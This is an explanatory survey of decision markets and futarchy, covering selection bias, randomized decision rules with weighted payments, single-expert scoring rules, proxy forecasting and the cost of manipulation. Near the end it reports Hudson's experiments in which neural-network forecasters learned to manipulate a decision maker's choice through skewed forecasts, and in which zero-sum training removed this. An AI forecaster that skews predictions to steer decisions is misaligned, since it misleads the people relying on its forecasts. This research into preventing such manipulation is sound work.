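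Some decisions, such as national elections, can't be made by following a market's prices. Hanson has suggested counting bets about a president's effects only if the vote is very close, when the winner is nearly a matter of luck. But as Dynomight points out, a close result may have effects of its own. If one candidate would respond to a narrow defeat by encouraging riots, a market that counts only narrow results will make that candidate's opponent look dangerous.

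Traders could instead bet separately on each combination of circumstances. With one market for Clinton winning and Kim staying in power, another for Clinton winning and Kim losing power, and the same two for Bush, voters could compare the candidates under the same outcome for Kim. Anders objects that the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of circumstances. Two candidates and ten yes-or-no circumstances would need 2,048 markets, and the exchange would refund the bets in nearly all of them. Somebody would also have to know which circumstances mattered.

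Waiting until just before the decision helps with circumstances that become public by then. Once everyone knows whether Kim has fallen, uncertainty about his fall no longer biases the prices. But Anders notes that some information appears only with the decision itself. Suppose a referendum on a 70% income tax is held on the same day as a presidential election in which Bernie Sanders is running. High left-wing turnout would make both the tax and a Sanders victory more likely. The price of a Sanders victory conditional on the tax passing would therefore be high even if the tax did nothing to help him, and nobody could correct for turnout before the exit polls.

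### When the market makes the decision

Hanson's simplest remedy is to have the prices determine the decision. He argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that isn't reflected in the prices. Choosing at random some of the time would also help, because those choices would not depend on hidden information.

Dynomight doubts that letting the market decide is enough, because each trader can still learn from what the others do. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested using markets to predict which banned commenters he would reinstate if he read their appeals. Suppose he reads an appeal only if its market price is above 25%, and a trader thinks a price of 30% should be 20%. If she sells and is right, other traders will probably push the price below 25%, and the market will refund her bet. If she is wrong, the price will stay up and she will probably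 lose money. She therefore has little reason to sell, and without sellers like her the price stays too high.

This reasoning weakens for a trader whose own bet would decide whether the option is chosen. For example, she may think a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, and the organiser will flip it only if its price closes above 50 cents. She might pay 45 cents, trusting that the price will pass 50 only if somebody has found out that the coin favours heads. But if she pushes the price to 51 cents herself just before the close, she learns nothing from it and has bought a contract worth 40 cents. Selection can therefore inflate the prices of options that nobody expects to be chosen without causing them to be chosen. This works only if traders know when the market will close, so it fails in Dynomight's second game.

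According to a later argument against futarchy, a market can create the bias without any outside information. Suppose a government uses a market to decide whether to build a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. Good and bad times are equally likely. National welfare will be 100 in good times and 80 in bad times, and the statue would lower it by 1 in either case. If traders believe that such monuments are approved mostly in good times, they will take approval as a sign of good times. If the chance of good times is 75% given approval and 25% given rejection, expected welfare is 94 with the statue and 85 without it, so the market approves the statue even though everyone knows it would lower welfare.

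The argument is right that rational traders would not ignore what approval reveals, but it assumes that approval depends on the state of the economy. With prices of 94 conditional on approval and 85 conditional on rejection, the highest-price rule would approve the statue in bad times as well, so approval would no longer be good news. Expected welfare given approval would fall to 89, the average of good and bad times less the cost of the statue. The price conditional on rejection could stay at 85 only if traders believed that rejection would signal a slump. A trader who bought those contracts just before the close, until their price passed 89, would know that she had caused the rejection herself, so she would expect them to be worth 90, more than she had paid. The traders' unfounded belief could survive if nobody had enough money to overturn it, or if every potential buyer feared that the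 others knew something worse about the economy. That is a real possibility in a thin market or an uncertain economy, but the argument does not show that it would be the normal result.

Hanson and Dynomight agree about the arithmetic and mostly disagree about which conditions real decisions meet. Hanson's argument requires that prices reflect everything that influences the decision by the time the decision maker uses them, and that the bets be conditional on the decision maker's own act. A market conditional on a board's vote to dismiss the chief executive can meet the second requirement, but one conditional on his departure can't, since he might leave after a hostile takeover. Dynomight's warning applies whenever the choice depends on something relevant that traders have yet to learn. This is usually the case when a board looks at the prices and then consults its lawyers, so prices used only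 as advice deserve the same caution as any other correlation.

Promising to follow the prices removes much of this problem but has drawbacks. Anders points out that a decision maker can make the promise for only one measure of success per decision, because following two markets might require different actions. The promise also gives the last trader a reason to lie.

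## How random choice restores honest incentives, and what it costs

A decision maker can take away the last trader's reason to lie by giving every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices (which Chen and colleagues call full support), and paying more for forecasts about the unlikely actions. They proved that this combination makes honesty the most profitable choice for any myopic trader who cares only about her average winnings from the market.

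### Dividing by the chance of the action

Full support is necessary because no formula can reward honesty about an action that the company would never take, which is also why the highest-price rule fails. The company can make the chance of choosing wind as small as it likes, but not zero.

Giving unlikely actions a small chance of being chosen is not enough by itself, because traders would still care much more about their forecasts for the likely action. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If the assistant usually marks the first question, students will neglect the others. The solution is to divide each mark by the chance of marking that question, so that a question the assistant marks one time in ten counts ten times as much when it is marked. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

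In a decision market, a trader who changed the forecast for action a receives

[S(new forecast for a, w) − S(old forecast for a, w)] / R(a)

if the company takes action a and the outcome is w. R(a) is the probability that the decision rule gave to that action. Write D(a) for the average improvement in score that she expects if the company takes action a. With two actions, her expected payment is

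R(solar) × D(solar)/R(solar) + R(wind) × D(wind)/R(wind) = D(solar) + D(wind)

The probabilities cancel, so she expects the same payment as she would from two ordinary prediction markets, one on solar and one on wind, both certain to settle. Each D is highest when she reports what she believes. She can still influence the company's choice, but she no longer gains from doing so.

### Solar and wind again

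The trader in the earlier example thought that solar had a 1/3 chance of profit when the market said 2/3, and agreed with the market that wind had a 2/5 chance. Under the highest-price rule she earned nothing by being honest and expected 2/9 if she also claimed that wind was certain to fail. Suppose the company now chooses the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time:

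| | Honest report | Lie that wind will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company chooses solar | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that the company chooses wind | 90% | 10% |
| Expected improvement in score for solar | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Expected improvement in score for wind | 0 | −0.32 |
| Expected payment with weighting | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Expected payment without weighting | 0.02 | 0.17 |

With weighting, she earns the full 2/9 if she reports honestly. Her correction to the solar forecast counts only one time in ten, but when it does, it counts ten times as much. If she lies, she earns the same amount on solar but loses 0.32 on wind, for an expected net loss of about 0.10.

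Without weighting, the lie is still much more profitable than honesty. A smaller lie that puts wind just below 1/3 is even more profitable, and it would beat honesty until the less favoured action had about a 49% chance of being chosen. A company that only randomized would therefore need nearly a coin toss to keep her honest. This fits the experiment by Teschner and colleagues, in which a random rule that favoured the higher price left prices about as inaccurate as the highest-price rule did.

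If the company fixes the probabilities in advance and ignores the prices, traders can't influence which bets count, so weighting isn't needed for honesty. But a company that never used the prices would have little reason to run the market.

Traders only have to trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen, and don't have to know the probabilities when they trade. The company can look at the final prices, choose any probabilities above zero, and use those same probabilities to calculate the payments.

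### Correcting selection bias

Weighting can also remove decision selection bias, the problem that misled Ann's friends. Suppose Ann now draws lots each morning, giving the taxi a 90% chance when she is running late and a 10% chance when she is in good time. This randomness reduces the bias, but if bets pay at the normal rate, a taxi contract is worth 63 cents and a bus contract 74 cents, so the prices still wrongly favour the bus.

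If the organiser instead divides every gain and loss by the chance Ann gave her choice that morning, late days and good days count equally for both contracts. The taxi contract is then worth 75 cents and the bus contract 50 cents, which are the correct averages. For this to work, Ann has to report the chances accurately each day, although she can do so after the betting closes.

Dynomight proposed a version of this for Scott Alexander's market on banned commenters. Alexander would read every appeal with a final price above 25% and one in ten of the rest, and bets on those rarely read appeals would be ten times as large. A bet of $1 against $4 would become $10 against $40. A trader who thinks a price of 30% should be 20% would then have a reason to sell, because pushing the price below 25% would no longer wipe out her expected winnings.

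### Traders outside the theorem

Weighting makes a decision market equivalent to a set of prediction markets, so a trader who plans several trades ahead may still gain by bluffing.

Chen and colleagues point out that this equivalence also has a benefit. If each trader's private information about one action is unrelated to the other actions, existing results for prediction markets carry over, and prices eventually reflect everything the traders know, even if they plan ahead. But information often bears on several actions. Someone who learns that electricity prices will rise knows something about both solar and wind, and trading on solar may reveal what she knows before she has traded on wind. Chen and colleagues leave this case open. Ruberry, one of those colleagues, also says in *Prediction Markets* (2013) that it is unclear whether decision markets with honest incentives will combine what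 traders know.

Risk aversion is a more immediate problem. Suppose each unit of score is worth $100. If the solar and wind trader reports honestly, she gets nothing nine times out of ten, and otherwise wins or loses $667. If she instead lowers the wind forecast to 32%, solar becomes the favourite. Her expected profit drops from $22.22 to $20.94, but the most she can lose drops from $667 to $205. A cautious trader might give up $1.28 in expected profit to reduce her risk, and the company would then choose the worse action 90% of the time.

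Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that experts care only about their average winnings when the rewards are fairly small. Weighting makes this assumption harder to defend because it turns modest rewards into large ones. Wang and Pfeiffer programmed their software agents to raise their average scores, so the assumption held in their simulation. With weighted payments, a group of agents that each held some of the clues learned as efficiently as a single agent that had all of them, but cautious people might not do so well.

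The theorem also assumes that traders don't care which action the company takes. A trader who would make money from a solar contract could still raise the chance that the company chooses solar from 10% to 90%.

### Large payments for unlikely actions

The most obvious drawback of random choice is that the company sometimes takes an action it believes is worse. In the example, the honest trader convinces the company that wind is better, but it still invests in solar one time in ten. This lowers its chance of profit by 0.7 percentage points, whereas the successful lie under the highest-price rule lowered it by 6.7 points. The loss from randomizing is small here because the two actions are almost equally good. If solar were certain to fail, the loss would be 4 points, and the company would take that loss even if nobody had planned to lie.

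The company could reduce this cost by making solar less likely, but the payments would then grow. The table shows what happens to the honest trader's payment for correcting the solar forecast:

| Chance that the company chooses solar | Amount she wins or loses if it does | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $67 | $22 |
| 10% | $667 | $22 |
| 1% | $6,667 | $22 |
| One in a million | $67 million | $22 |

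The sponsor pays the same on average, but it must be able to pay the largest amount it could owe. Chen and colleagues show that, unlike in an ordinary prediction market, the sponsor's losses have no upper limit if the rule allows the probability of choosing an action to get arbitrarily close to zero.

They suggest working backwards from the budget. For each action, the sponsor calculates the most it might owe before weighting and divides this by the budget to get the minimum probability of choosing that action. In the example, the sponsor might owe $67 for the solar forecast, so it must choose solar with at least a 6.7% chance on a budget of $1,000, or 0.67% on a budget of $10,000. The favourite gets the remaining probability. Each time the sponsor halves the chance of taking the worse action, it must double the money it sets aside. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than 100%, the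 budget is too small for any rule.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) cites these volatile payments and large possible losses as reasons to look for schemes that don't choose at random.

### Keeping the promise

Suppose the company draws lots and gets solar, but the traders' forecasts favor wind. Trading is over and the company already has the honest forecasts it wanted, so it would now be better off ignoring the draw. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a project manager who ran such a market would have to risk hiring the slower developer, and call this "simply not credible behavior".

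Traders have less reason to be honest if they doubt that the company will go through with an unlucky draw. The solar and wind trader, for example, could no longer count on the rare large payment that rewards her honesty. Honesty pays her more than lowering wind to 32% only if she believes the company will honour at least about 95% of unlucky draws. A public lottery could prove that the draw was fair, but the company would still have to act on it.

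Ruberry leaves open whether real decision makers would do so. He also suggests that traders might be altruistic enough in practice for a company to follow the prices without randomizing. The experiment by Teschner and colleagues offers some support for this, though the stakes were only a few dollars.

### Actions too dangerous to try

Random choice is unacceptable if one of the actions could be catastrophic. Dynomight recommends randomizing some decisions but hopes NATO won't randomize a decision on a no-fly zone. Reducing the chance to one in a million might make the danger tolerable in some cases, but a correction worth $67 in an ordinary market would then require a $67 million payment.

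The decision maker could leave the dangerous action out of the draw. Traders would then have no reason to forecast that action honestly, though they would still have one for the other actions. This matters little if everyone already knows that the action is too dangerous, but a great deal if the decision maker was relying on the market to find out. Suppose a trader discovers that an apparently safe AI system is dangerous. If the laboratory listened to her warning and cancelled the release, the market would refund her bets and she would earn nothing.

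One compromise would be to reject some approved actions at random but never take an action that the market had rejected. This fails in the solar and wind example if solar is the dangerous option. If the trader honestly reports a 1/3 chance of success, solar falls behind wind, the company never tries it, and she earns nothing. If she reports 41%, solar stays just ahead of wind and she expects to earn 0.21. She is better off giving a warning that is too weak to change the decision. A separate safety review could remove unacceptable options before the market compares the rest, but then the market wouldn't help with the most important judgement.

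### Contracts that pay more than a dollar

Most traders are more used to buying contracts than to reporting probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer therefore designed a version of the weighted market with tradable contracts. If the company takes an action and makes a profit, a contract on that action pays $1 divided by the chance the company had of choosing it. Otherwise the contract pays nothing, and the trader gets no refund.

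If the company has a 90% chance of choosing wind, a winning wind contract pays $1.11. A trader who gives wind a 2/5 chance of profit values the contract at 0.9 × 2/5 × $1.11, or 40 cents. A winning solar contract pays $10, so a trader who gives solar a 1/3 chance of profit values it at 0.1 × 1/3 × $10, or 33 cents. The prices can therefore still be read as conditional probabilities, and traders expect to earn the same as they would from weighted scores.

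The difference is that the sponsor bears the risk of a large loss. A trader can't lose more than she paid for her contracts, so the sponsor doesn't have to collect money from her afterwards. But the sponsor might have to pay $10 for a contract it sold for less than $1. Traders can buy as many solar contracts as they like, so no deposit the sponsor sets aside beforehand is sure to be large enough.

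In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, a trader raises the forecast for one action from 50% to 88% and lowers the forecast for another from 50% to 27%. If the first action has a 10% chance of being taken, the largest possible losses under their logarithmic formula are:

| | Trader | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | $14.30 | $5.70 |
| Tradable contracts | $2.10 | $17.90 |

Wang and Pfeiffer show that the sponsor can shift the risk back by having traders sell contracts to it instead of buying them. Alternatively, an insurer could take on the part of the risk that depends only on which action the company draws. It would not need an opinion about solar or wind, but would need enough money to pay out after an unlikely draw.

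### Testing one study in twenty

Random choice is easier to accept when a poor choice does little harm. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to use it in SCORE, the programme of replication forecasts mentioned earlier. SCORE expected to repeat about 100 of its roughly 3,000 studies with new data and to check about 150 others against existing data. Traders who guessed which studies these would be might have ignored the rest.

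The simplest version of the plan gives each study a 5% chance of being tested. If a study is tested, its traders receive 20 times the normal payment, and if it isn't, they receive nothing. Since prices can't affect the 5% chance, traders would have a reason to be honest even without the larger payments. Multiplying by 20 makes their expected earnings as high as if the programme tested every study, so careful research is still worth their time.

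Liu and colleagues hoped that forecasts would eventually help decide which studies to test, so that scarce replications could go to the most doubtful ones. For example, a programme might give doubtful studies a 20% chance of being tested and apparently solid ones a 2% chance. It would then multiply payments by 5 for the doubtful studies and by 50 for the solid ones, which would stop traders from profiting by making a study look doubtful to get it tested. They suggest that AI conferences could use forecasts in a similar way to choose papers for spot checks. However, SCORE sampled its studies at random within groups, so it did not test whether weighting keeps traders honest when prices influence the choice.

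Such markets can also be thin. In the first round, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six per claim. Traders would have to wait about a year for any replication results, and Liu and colleagues worried that the delay would put people off. With so many markets, though, luck tends to even out. Someone who bet on all 300 claims could expect about 15 of those bets to count, which is much less of a gamble than a single bet with a one-in-twenty chance of counting.

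### Cancelling almost every market

Dynomight's simplest proposal is to roll a 20-sided die after the betting closes. If it lands on 1 to 19, the organiser refunds every bet and can decide however she likes, including by following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin toss makes the decision. A research funder with a hundred expensive trials to choose from could use the same method by funding five at random, paying out the bets on those, and using the prices on the rest to choose ten more.

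This avoids both main problems with the highest-price rule. Traders can't influence which bets will count, so steering the choice can't increase their winnings. The decision maker's private information can't bias the prices either, because she doesn't use it when the bets count.

Random choice also changes how a market would handle Newcomb's problem, in which futarchy would normally take only the closed box. Suppose the predictor can't foresee the die roll or the coin toss. When the bets count, the contents of the closed box are independent of the coin toss, so the chance of finding the million is the same for both choices. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, and the market recommends it, as causal decision theory does. The predictor expects this and leaves the closed box empty. If the predictor could also foresee the coin toss, the prices would again favour taking only the closed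 box.

A more extreme version would cancel 99.9% of markets and decide the remaining 0.1% at random. The decision maker could choose freely in almost every case, but traders would almost never be paid. To give them the same expected reward, a sponsor who would normally spend $10,000 on attracting traders would have to offer $10 million, and would most likely get it all back.

The main objection is that this ties up a great deal of money. Suppose a trader can buy contracts for 40 cents that she believes are worth 50. If she deposits $1,000 for a year, she expects to gain $250 if the bets count. With a 0.1% chance that they will, her expected gain is only 25 cents, while a safe investment paying 5% interest would earn her $50. With Dynomight's 5% chance, she would expect $12.50. If the die were rolled after a week, she would usually get her money back then, having lost only about $1 in interest.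 That would make the 5% version worthwhile, but not the 0.1% version.

Supporters reply that the same money can back many markets at once. If 1,000 markets shared a single draw, so that exactly one would count, a bank could split each dollar into 1,000 tickets, one for each market, and pay $1 for the ticket whose market counts. The bank takes no risk, as with Hanson's tickets on Clinton's re-election. Each ticket should cost about a tenth of a cent, so for $1 the trader could bet with tickets worth $1,000 if her market counts. On average she would turn that dollar into $1.25, a much better return than 5% interest. The sponsor could fund its $10 million offer in the same way for about $10,000.

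This largely solves the problem of idle money, but it doesn't make the bets safer. The trader would lose her dollar 999 times out of 1,000, and would need to bet on many markets before her skill outweighed her luck. The scheme also needs 1,000 decision makers willing to join the same draw. The decision maker whose market counts would have to let a coin toss decide, and would be as tempted to back out as the company that drew solar.

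## Ways to get honest advice without random choice

A company that won't carry out a bad option picked at random can still get honest advice if it settles for less information or accepts stronger assumptions about the people it asks. Othman and Sandholm found the simplest way, which is to ask one expert and pay her more when the outcome is good.

### Paying one expert for success

An ordinary scoring rule can give even a lone expert a reason to steer the choice, because it pays more when the outcome is easier to predict. Suppose an expert gives solar a 1/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. She is surer that solar will fail, so under the quadratic rule an honest forecast earns her 0.56 on average if the company chooses solar and 0.52 if it chooses wind. She would therefore prefer that the company choose solar, even though she thinks wind is more likely to make a profit.

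Othman and Sandholm's rule treats success and failure differently. If the expert gives a probability p to the action that the company takes, she receives

1 − (1 − p)² if it succeeds, and −p² if it fails.

| Action taken | Chance she reports | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 40% (honest) | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| Wind | 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.12 |
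| Solar | 33% (honest) | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Solar | 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.04 |

If she reports p but believes q, her expected payment is q² − (p − q)². The second term is zero only when she reports honestly, and the first is larger for the better action. She therefore does best by letting the company choose wind and reporting 40%. Paying her an additional fixed fee of 1 would ensure that she never owed money, without changing her incentives.

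Under this rule, the expert earns half the quadratic score, plus half a unit if the chosen action succeeds or minus half a unit if it fails. That adjustment is just large enough to outweigh the appeal of a predictable failure. But the company learns little about the action it rejects. Any forecast for solar below 40% would earn the expert the same amount, so the company can't tell whether the choice was close.

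### When a recommendation is enough

Chen and colleagues generalized this approach. In their version, the company asks one expert to recommend an action and predict its result, follows the recommendation, and pays her according to a formula. The most familiar formula gives her a percentage of the profit. Chen and colleagues call a formula a recommendation rule if it always leads the expert to recommend what the company would choose with the same information. She doesn't need to know the company's preferences.

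They proved that such a rule exists only if a convex function can represent those preferences. That is, it must be possible to give every gamble a value, with better gambles getting higher values, so that the value of a mixture of two gambles is never more than the average of their values. They also require the function to be well behaved at the extremes. Convexity is needed because the expert can tailor her forecast to any one gamble but must make a single compromise forecast for a mixture, so she never expects more from the mixture than the average of what the two gambles would pay her.

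A company that maximizes expected profit meets this condition, and so does a cautious company that maximizes expected utility, where utility measures how much it values each outcome. But a doctor with one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients might think it fairer to toss a coin than to pick either patient. No payment formula could make an expert strictly prefer to recommend the coin toss.

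### What the expert will reveal

When an action can only succeed or fail, its chance of success is the whole forecast. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a company learns less when there are more than two possible outcomes. A payment rule that never discourages the expert from recommending the best action can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of that action's outcome, its expected utility.

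Suppose each of two projects could earn nothing, $1 million or $2 million. The safer one has a 90% chance of earning $1 million and a 5% chance of each of the other results, while the riskier one is equally likely to produce any of the three. The company cares only about average profit, which is $1 million for both. If a rule paid the expert more for an honest forecast of the safer project, it would still do so if that project's average profit were slightly lower, and she would then recommend the worse project. The expected payment must therefore be the same for both, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that she also loses nothing by describing one as if it were the other. The company learns that the average profit is $1 million but can't rely on what she says about the risk. A rule can still penalize her for ruling out a result that then happens.

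They also show that all such rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, for example, reporting 40% is like paying 16 cents for 0.8 of a share that pays $1 on success. The price per share starts at zero and rises to 40 cents as she buys. She stops there because she thinks a share is worth 40 cents, so the amount she buys reveals her forecast. Owning any shares gives her a reason to recommend the best action.

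The expert can also make a separate recommendation for each thing the decision maker might privately know. Ann's adviser could recommend a taxi if she is running late and, separately, a taxi if she is in good time. This avoids the selection bias that distorted her friends' market.

A company can get the full forecast for the chosen action if it knows that no two actions are nearly equal in value. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest paying the expert the utility of the outcome plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the average utilities of any two actions differ by more than 0.05. If the bonus is never more than 0.05, an expert who steers the company to a worse action loses more than she could gain from the bonus. But the company has to know the size of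 the gap before it gets any advice, and a small gap allows only a small bonus.

These schemes assume that the expert doesn't otherwise care what the company does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies how to compensate an expert who does care.

### Why this does not make a market

Suppose a company runs a market with Othman and Sandholm's rule, paying each trader the score for her forecast minus the score for the previous one. The bonus for success is part of both scores, so it cancels out, and each trader gets exactly half of what the quadratic market would pay. The trader who thinks the market has overrated solar still earns nothing by being honest, and expects to earn 1/9 if she also claims that wind is certain to fail.

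The company could skip the subtraction and pay everyone for success, but then it would also pay traders who add no information. A trader who repeats the market's 2/3 forecast for solar, and believes it, expects to earn 0.44. A trader who has discovered that solar's chance is only 1/3, and that wind is better, expects to earn 0.16 for a warning that changes the decision. She still has a reason to give the warning, since nothing else would pay her more, but her expected pay depends on the chosen project's chance of success rather than on how much her information improves the decision.

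Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this problem is hard to avoid. If an expert's private information could favor any action, a scheme that keeps her honest cannot pay her in proportion to how much she changes the forecast. It also cannot let her profit from the project's failure, since she might then recommend a project she expects to fail. She therefore cannot bet against the project, which is how traders in an ordinary market correct a price that is too high. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying experts according to how valuable their information was expected to be, which the company would have to estimate itself.

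Honest schemes for groups have been proposed, but they are cumbersome. In one, each expert reveals her evidence and says what she would recommend for every combination of evidence that the others might have. If ten other experts each hold one of two possible clues, she has to make 1,024 recommendations.

One expert could instead recommend an action for a share of the proceeds, while a second forecasts the result of that action and is paid for accuracy. This is safe as long as the second expert can't influence the recommendation, but then the company doesn't use her knowledge when it chooses. Chen and colleagues leave open how to combine several experts' recommendations and credit each expert properly.

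### Forecasting something else

Wang and Pfeiffer keep the market but change what the traders forecast. Suppose a company is choosing between two products and has secretly run a customer test on one of them. Traders take turns forecasting what a test of each product would show, without knowing which one the company tested. The company uses a market scoring rule to pay them for their forecasts of the tested product's result. It then combines the final forecasts with the test result and launches whichever product looks better.

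The test result is a proxy for the product's success. The company will know this result whichever product it launches, so traders can't earn more by influencing its choice.

The forecasts need some translation. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation, each clue is right two-thirds of the time. A trader who thinks a product has a 2/3 chance of success should therefore give a positive test a chance of

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

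or about 56%. The company must know how reliable the test is to work back from 56% to 2/3.

A poor proxy makes this difficult and also leaves traders with little to gain. The table shows what happens to this trader if the market starts at 50%:

| How often the test is right | Her honest forecast of a positive test | Expected reward, compared with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
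| 90% | 63.3% | 64% |
| 67% | 55.6% | 11% |
| 51% | 50.3% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 50.0% | None |

If a test is right 51% of the time, a one-percentage-point error in the forecast becomes a 50-point error in the estimate of the product's chance of success. The company could multiply the payments by 2,500 to restore the trader's expected reward, but she would then face the same kind of large gamble as a trader whose bets rarely count.

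A proxy can also be biased. If traders know that the customers in the test got free samples, they will honestly forecast a good result, which will mislead the company unless it also knows about the samples. A trader who learns that a rival is about to launch a better product earns nothing for that information if it doesn't affect the test. Wang and Pfeiffer exclude such cases by assuming that the traders' clues and the company's are related only through the product's true prospects.

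A company without a test of its own could give one adviser a share of the profits and use her private clue as the proxy. Alternatively, it could question two people separately and pay them for agreeing, with a penalty based on their earlier answers to stop them always saying the same thing. That would let it pay everyone without waiting to see how the product sells. But if an adviser told a trader what she was going to report, he could profit without knowing anything about the product.

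The people who settle the proxy also have to ignore the forecasts. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives an example in which a positive judgement has a 50% chance, but a forecast of 60% would sway the judge and raise the chance to 60%. Under a rule that charges the forecaster her squared error, she gains 0.01 on average by exaggerating. Della Penna shows that honesty remains the more profitable choice under a limited amount of such influence if it would be more profitable by a large enough margin without it.

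Wang and Pfeiffer tested the version with a company's own signal on three simulated traders and a simulated decision maker that all learned by trial and error. After about 5 million rounds, the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that had every clue. The simulation met all the assumptions about the signal, so it shows that software can learn this scheme, but not how well the scheme works when the signal is bad. The decision maker also chose partly at random while it was learning. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that someone who already knew how the forecasts related to success could choose the best action every time, but few companies have millions of similar decisions to learn this from.

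### Making forecasters compete

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) returns to forecasts of the real outcome and, with AI systems in mind, makes two or more forecasters compete. Each is paid the score for her own forecast of the chosen action minus the others' average score. These payments are zero-sum, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses.

In the published version, Hudson (2025) gives the example of patients who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Under the quadratic rule, a lone forecaster who reports honestly expects to score 0.82 if the hospital withholds the care and 0.68 if it provides it. She could get the higher score by claiming that the care is more dangerous than withholding it. Two honest competitors would have equal scores whichever option the hospital chose, so each would receive zero and have no reason to prefer the more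 predictable outcome.

The hospital also needs a suitable decision rule. Hudson's main rule takes the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action that looks best. Suppose a company is choosing between solar and wind, and two forecasters both know that solar has a 1/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. If one claims that wind is certain to fail, the company still uses the other's forecast and chooses wind, and she loses an average of 0.32 to her rival. If she instead exaggerates solar's chance to 50%, the company chooses solar and she loses an average of 0.06. If both understate wind's chance at 30%, the company chooses solar and neither gains, but either could gain by telling the truth about wind.

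Hudson proves that this works in general. In every equilibrium, where no forecaster could gain by changing only her own report, the company takes the best action and everyone forecasts its outcome honestly. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the other actions, though small errors there may not lower their scores. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scores can achieve this without treating some outcomes as better than others.

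The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. This matters a lot, since the solar and wind trader's original lie was profitable only because she knew more than the market she was correcting. Suppose one forecaster knows that solar's chance is 1/3, but her rival sincerely believes it is 2/3. The company follows the more favourable forecast, so it chooses solar despite her honest forecast, and she expects to earn 2/9 from the mistake.

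She can also gain by lying. If she knows that solar's chance is 35% and her rival thinks it is 10%, she can claim 41% so that solar beats wind. She expects to gain 0.12, compared with nothing if she is honest and the company chooses wind. Hudson lists weakening the assumption of shared knowledge as a problem for future work. The current scheme checks forecasters who know the same things but doesn't pool what different people know, and that pooling is the main reason to run a market.

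Averaging the forecasts would use more of the information, and Hudson proves that this also works for two forecasters if the decision maker has fairly ordinary preferences. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to get a good action chosen if the others' forecasts make it look bad. Another rule chooses an action the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. In theory this makes them honest about every action, but even a tiny error by any of them could lead to an arbitrary choice.

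Hudson tested zero-sum scores on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the choice. Networks trained only on their own accuracy got better at forecasting the chosen action but worse at forecasting the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both the forecasts and the decisions kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and worked fastest when the network competed against a slightly different version of itself.

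Hudson suggests that this last result is evidence about forecasters with different information. However, the two versions differed only because training randomly switched off parts of the network, which is not the same as one forecaster knowing something important that the other doesn't. The simulated decision maker also chose partly at random, favoring better-looking actions, so the main experiments did not test the rule of always taking the best-looking one.

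Unlike payments for success, Hudson's zero-sum payments can be calculated without putting a value on the outcome. Hudson considers this advantage important because people find it hard to specify everything they care about. The advantage is limited, though, because Hudson's decision maker has to compare whole forecasts, while a company that pays for success only has to value the one outcome that occurs. Zero-sum payments also average zero when everyone is honest, so human experts would need a separate fee to take part.

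The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the company learns | Number of experts | Is the best action always taken? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for success or shares in the project | The best action and its expected utility | One | Yes, according to the expert's beliefs | Hard to extend to a market |
| Payment for success plus a small accuracy bonus | The best action and a full forecast for it | One | Yes, if the bonus is smaller than the gap between actions | The company must know the gap in advance |
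| Proxy forecasting | Forecasts of a signal related to success | Many | Only as far as the signal and forecasts reveal it | A weak or biased proxy |
| Zero-sum scores | The best action and a full forecast for it | Two or more | Yes, in equilibrium | All the forecasters must know the true probabilities |

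## What it costs a trader with an outside stake to change the decision

Suppose a trader wants the company to choose a particular action regardless of its merits, perhaps because she sells the technology it would need. A market can't remove this outside stake and can only make her pay for moving prices that were already right. She will pay if the decision is worth more to her than she expects to lose.

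### The cost of moving a correct price

In a logarithmic market, a forecast earns b times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, where b is the market's liquidity. Doubling b doubles every gain and loss, so it takes twice as much money to move a price the same distance.

A trader who moves a price from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p) if the event happens and b ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. If p was correct, she expects to lose

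b × [p ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))]

With more than two outcomes, the bracket has one term for each outcome, equal to its true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of its true probability to its reported one. The sum of these terms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Chen, Gao and colleagues use in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* to measure what a trader gives up by misreporting. It is zero for an honest report and, for small misreports, grows roughly with the square of the gap between the reported and true probabilities.

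### Two ways to get the worse action

Suppose liquidity is $10,000, action A has a 60% chance of success, action B has a 50% chance, and both prices are correct. The company uses the highest-price rule, and the trader wants it to choose B.

She can raise B's price to just above 60 cents by buying about 4,055 contracts at an average price of 55 cents, or $2,231 in all. The company then chooses B, so her contracts are worth 50 cents each and she expects to lose $204. As in the example of the two developers, nobody gains by simply selling B back down, because the market would refund the sale.

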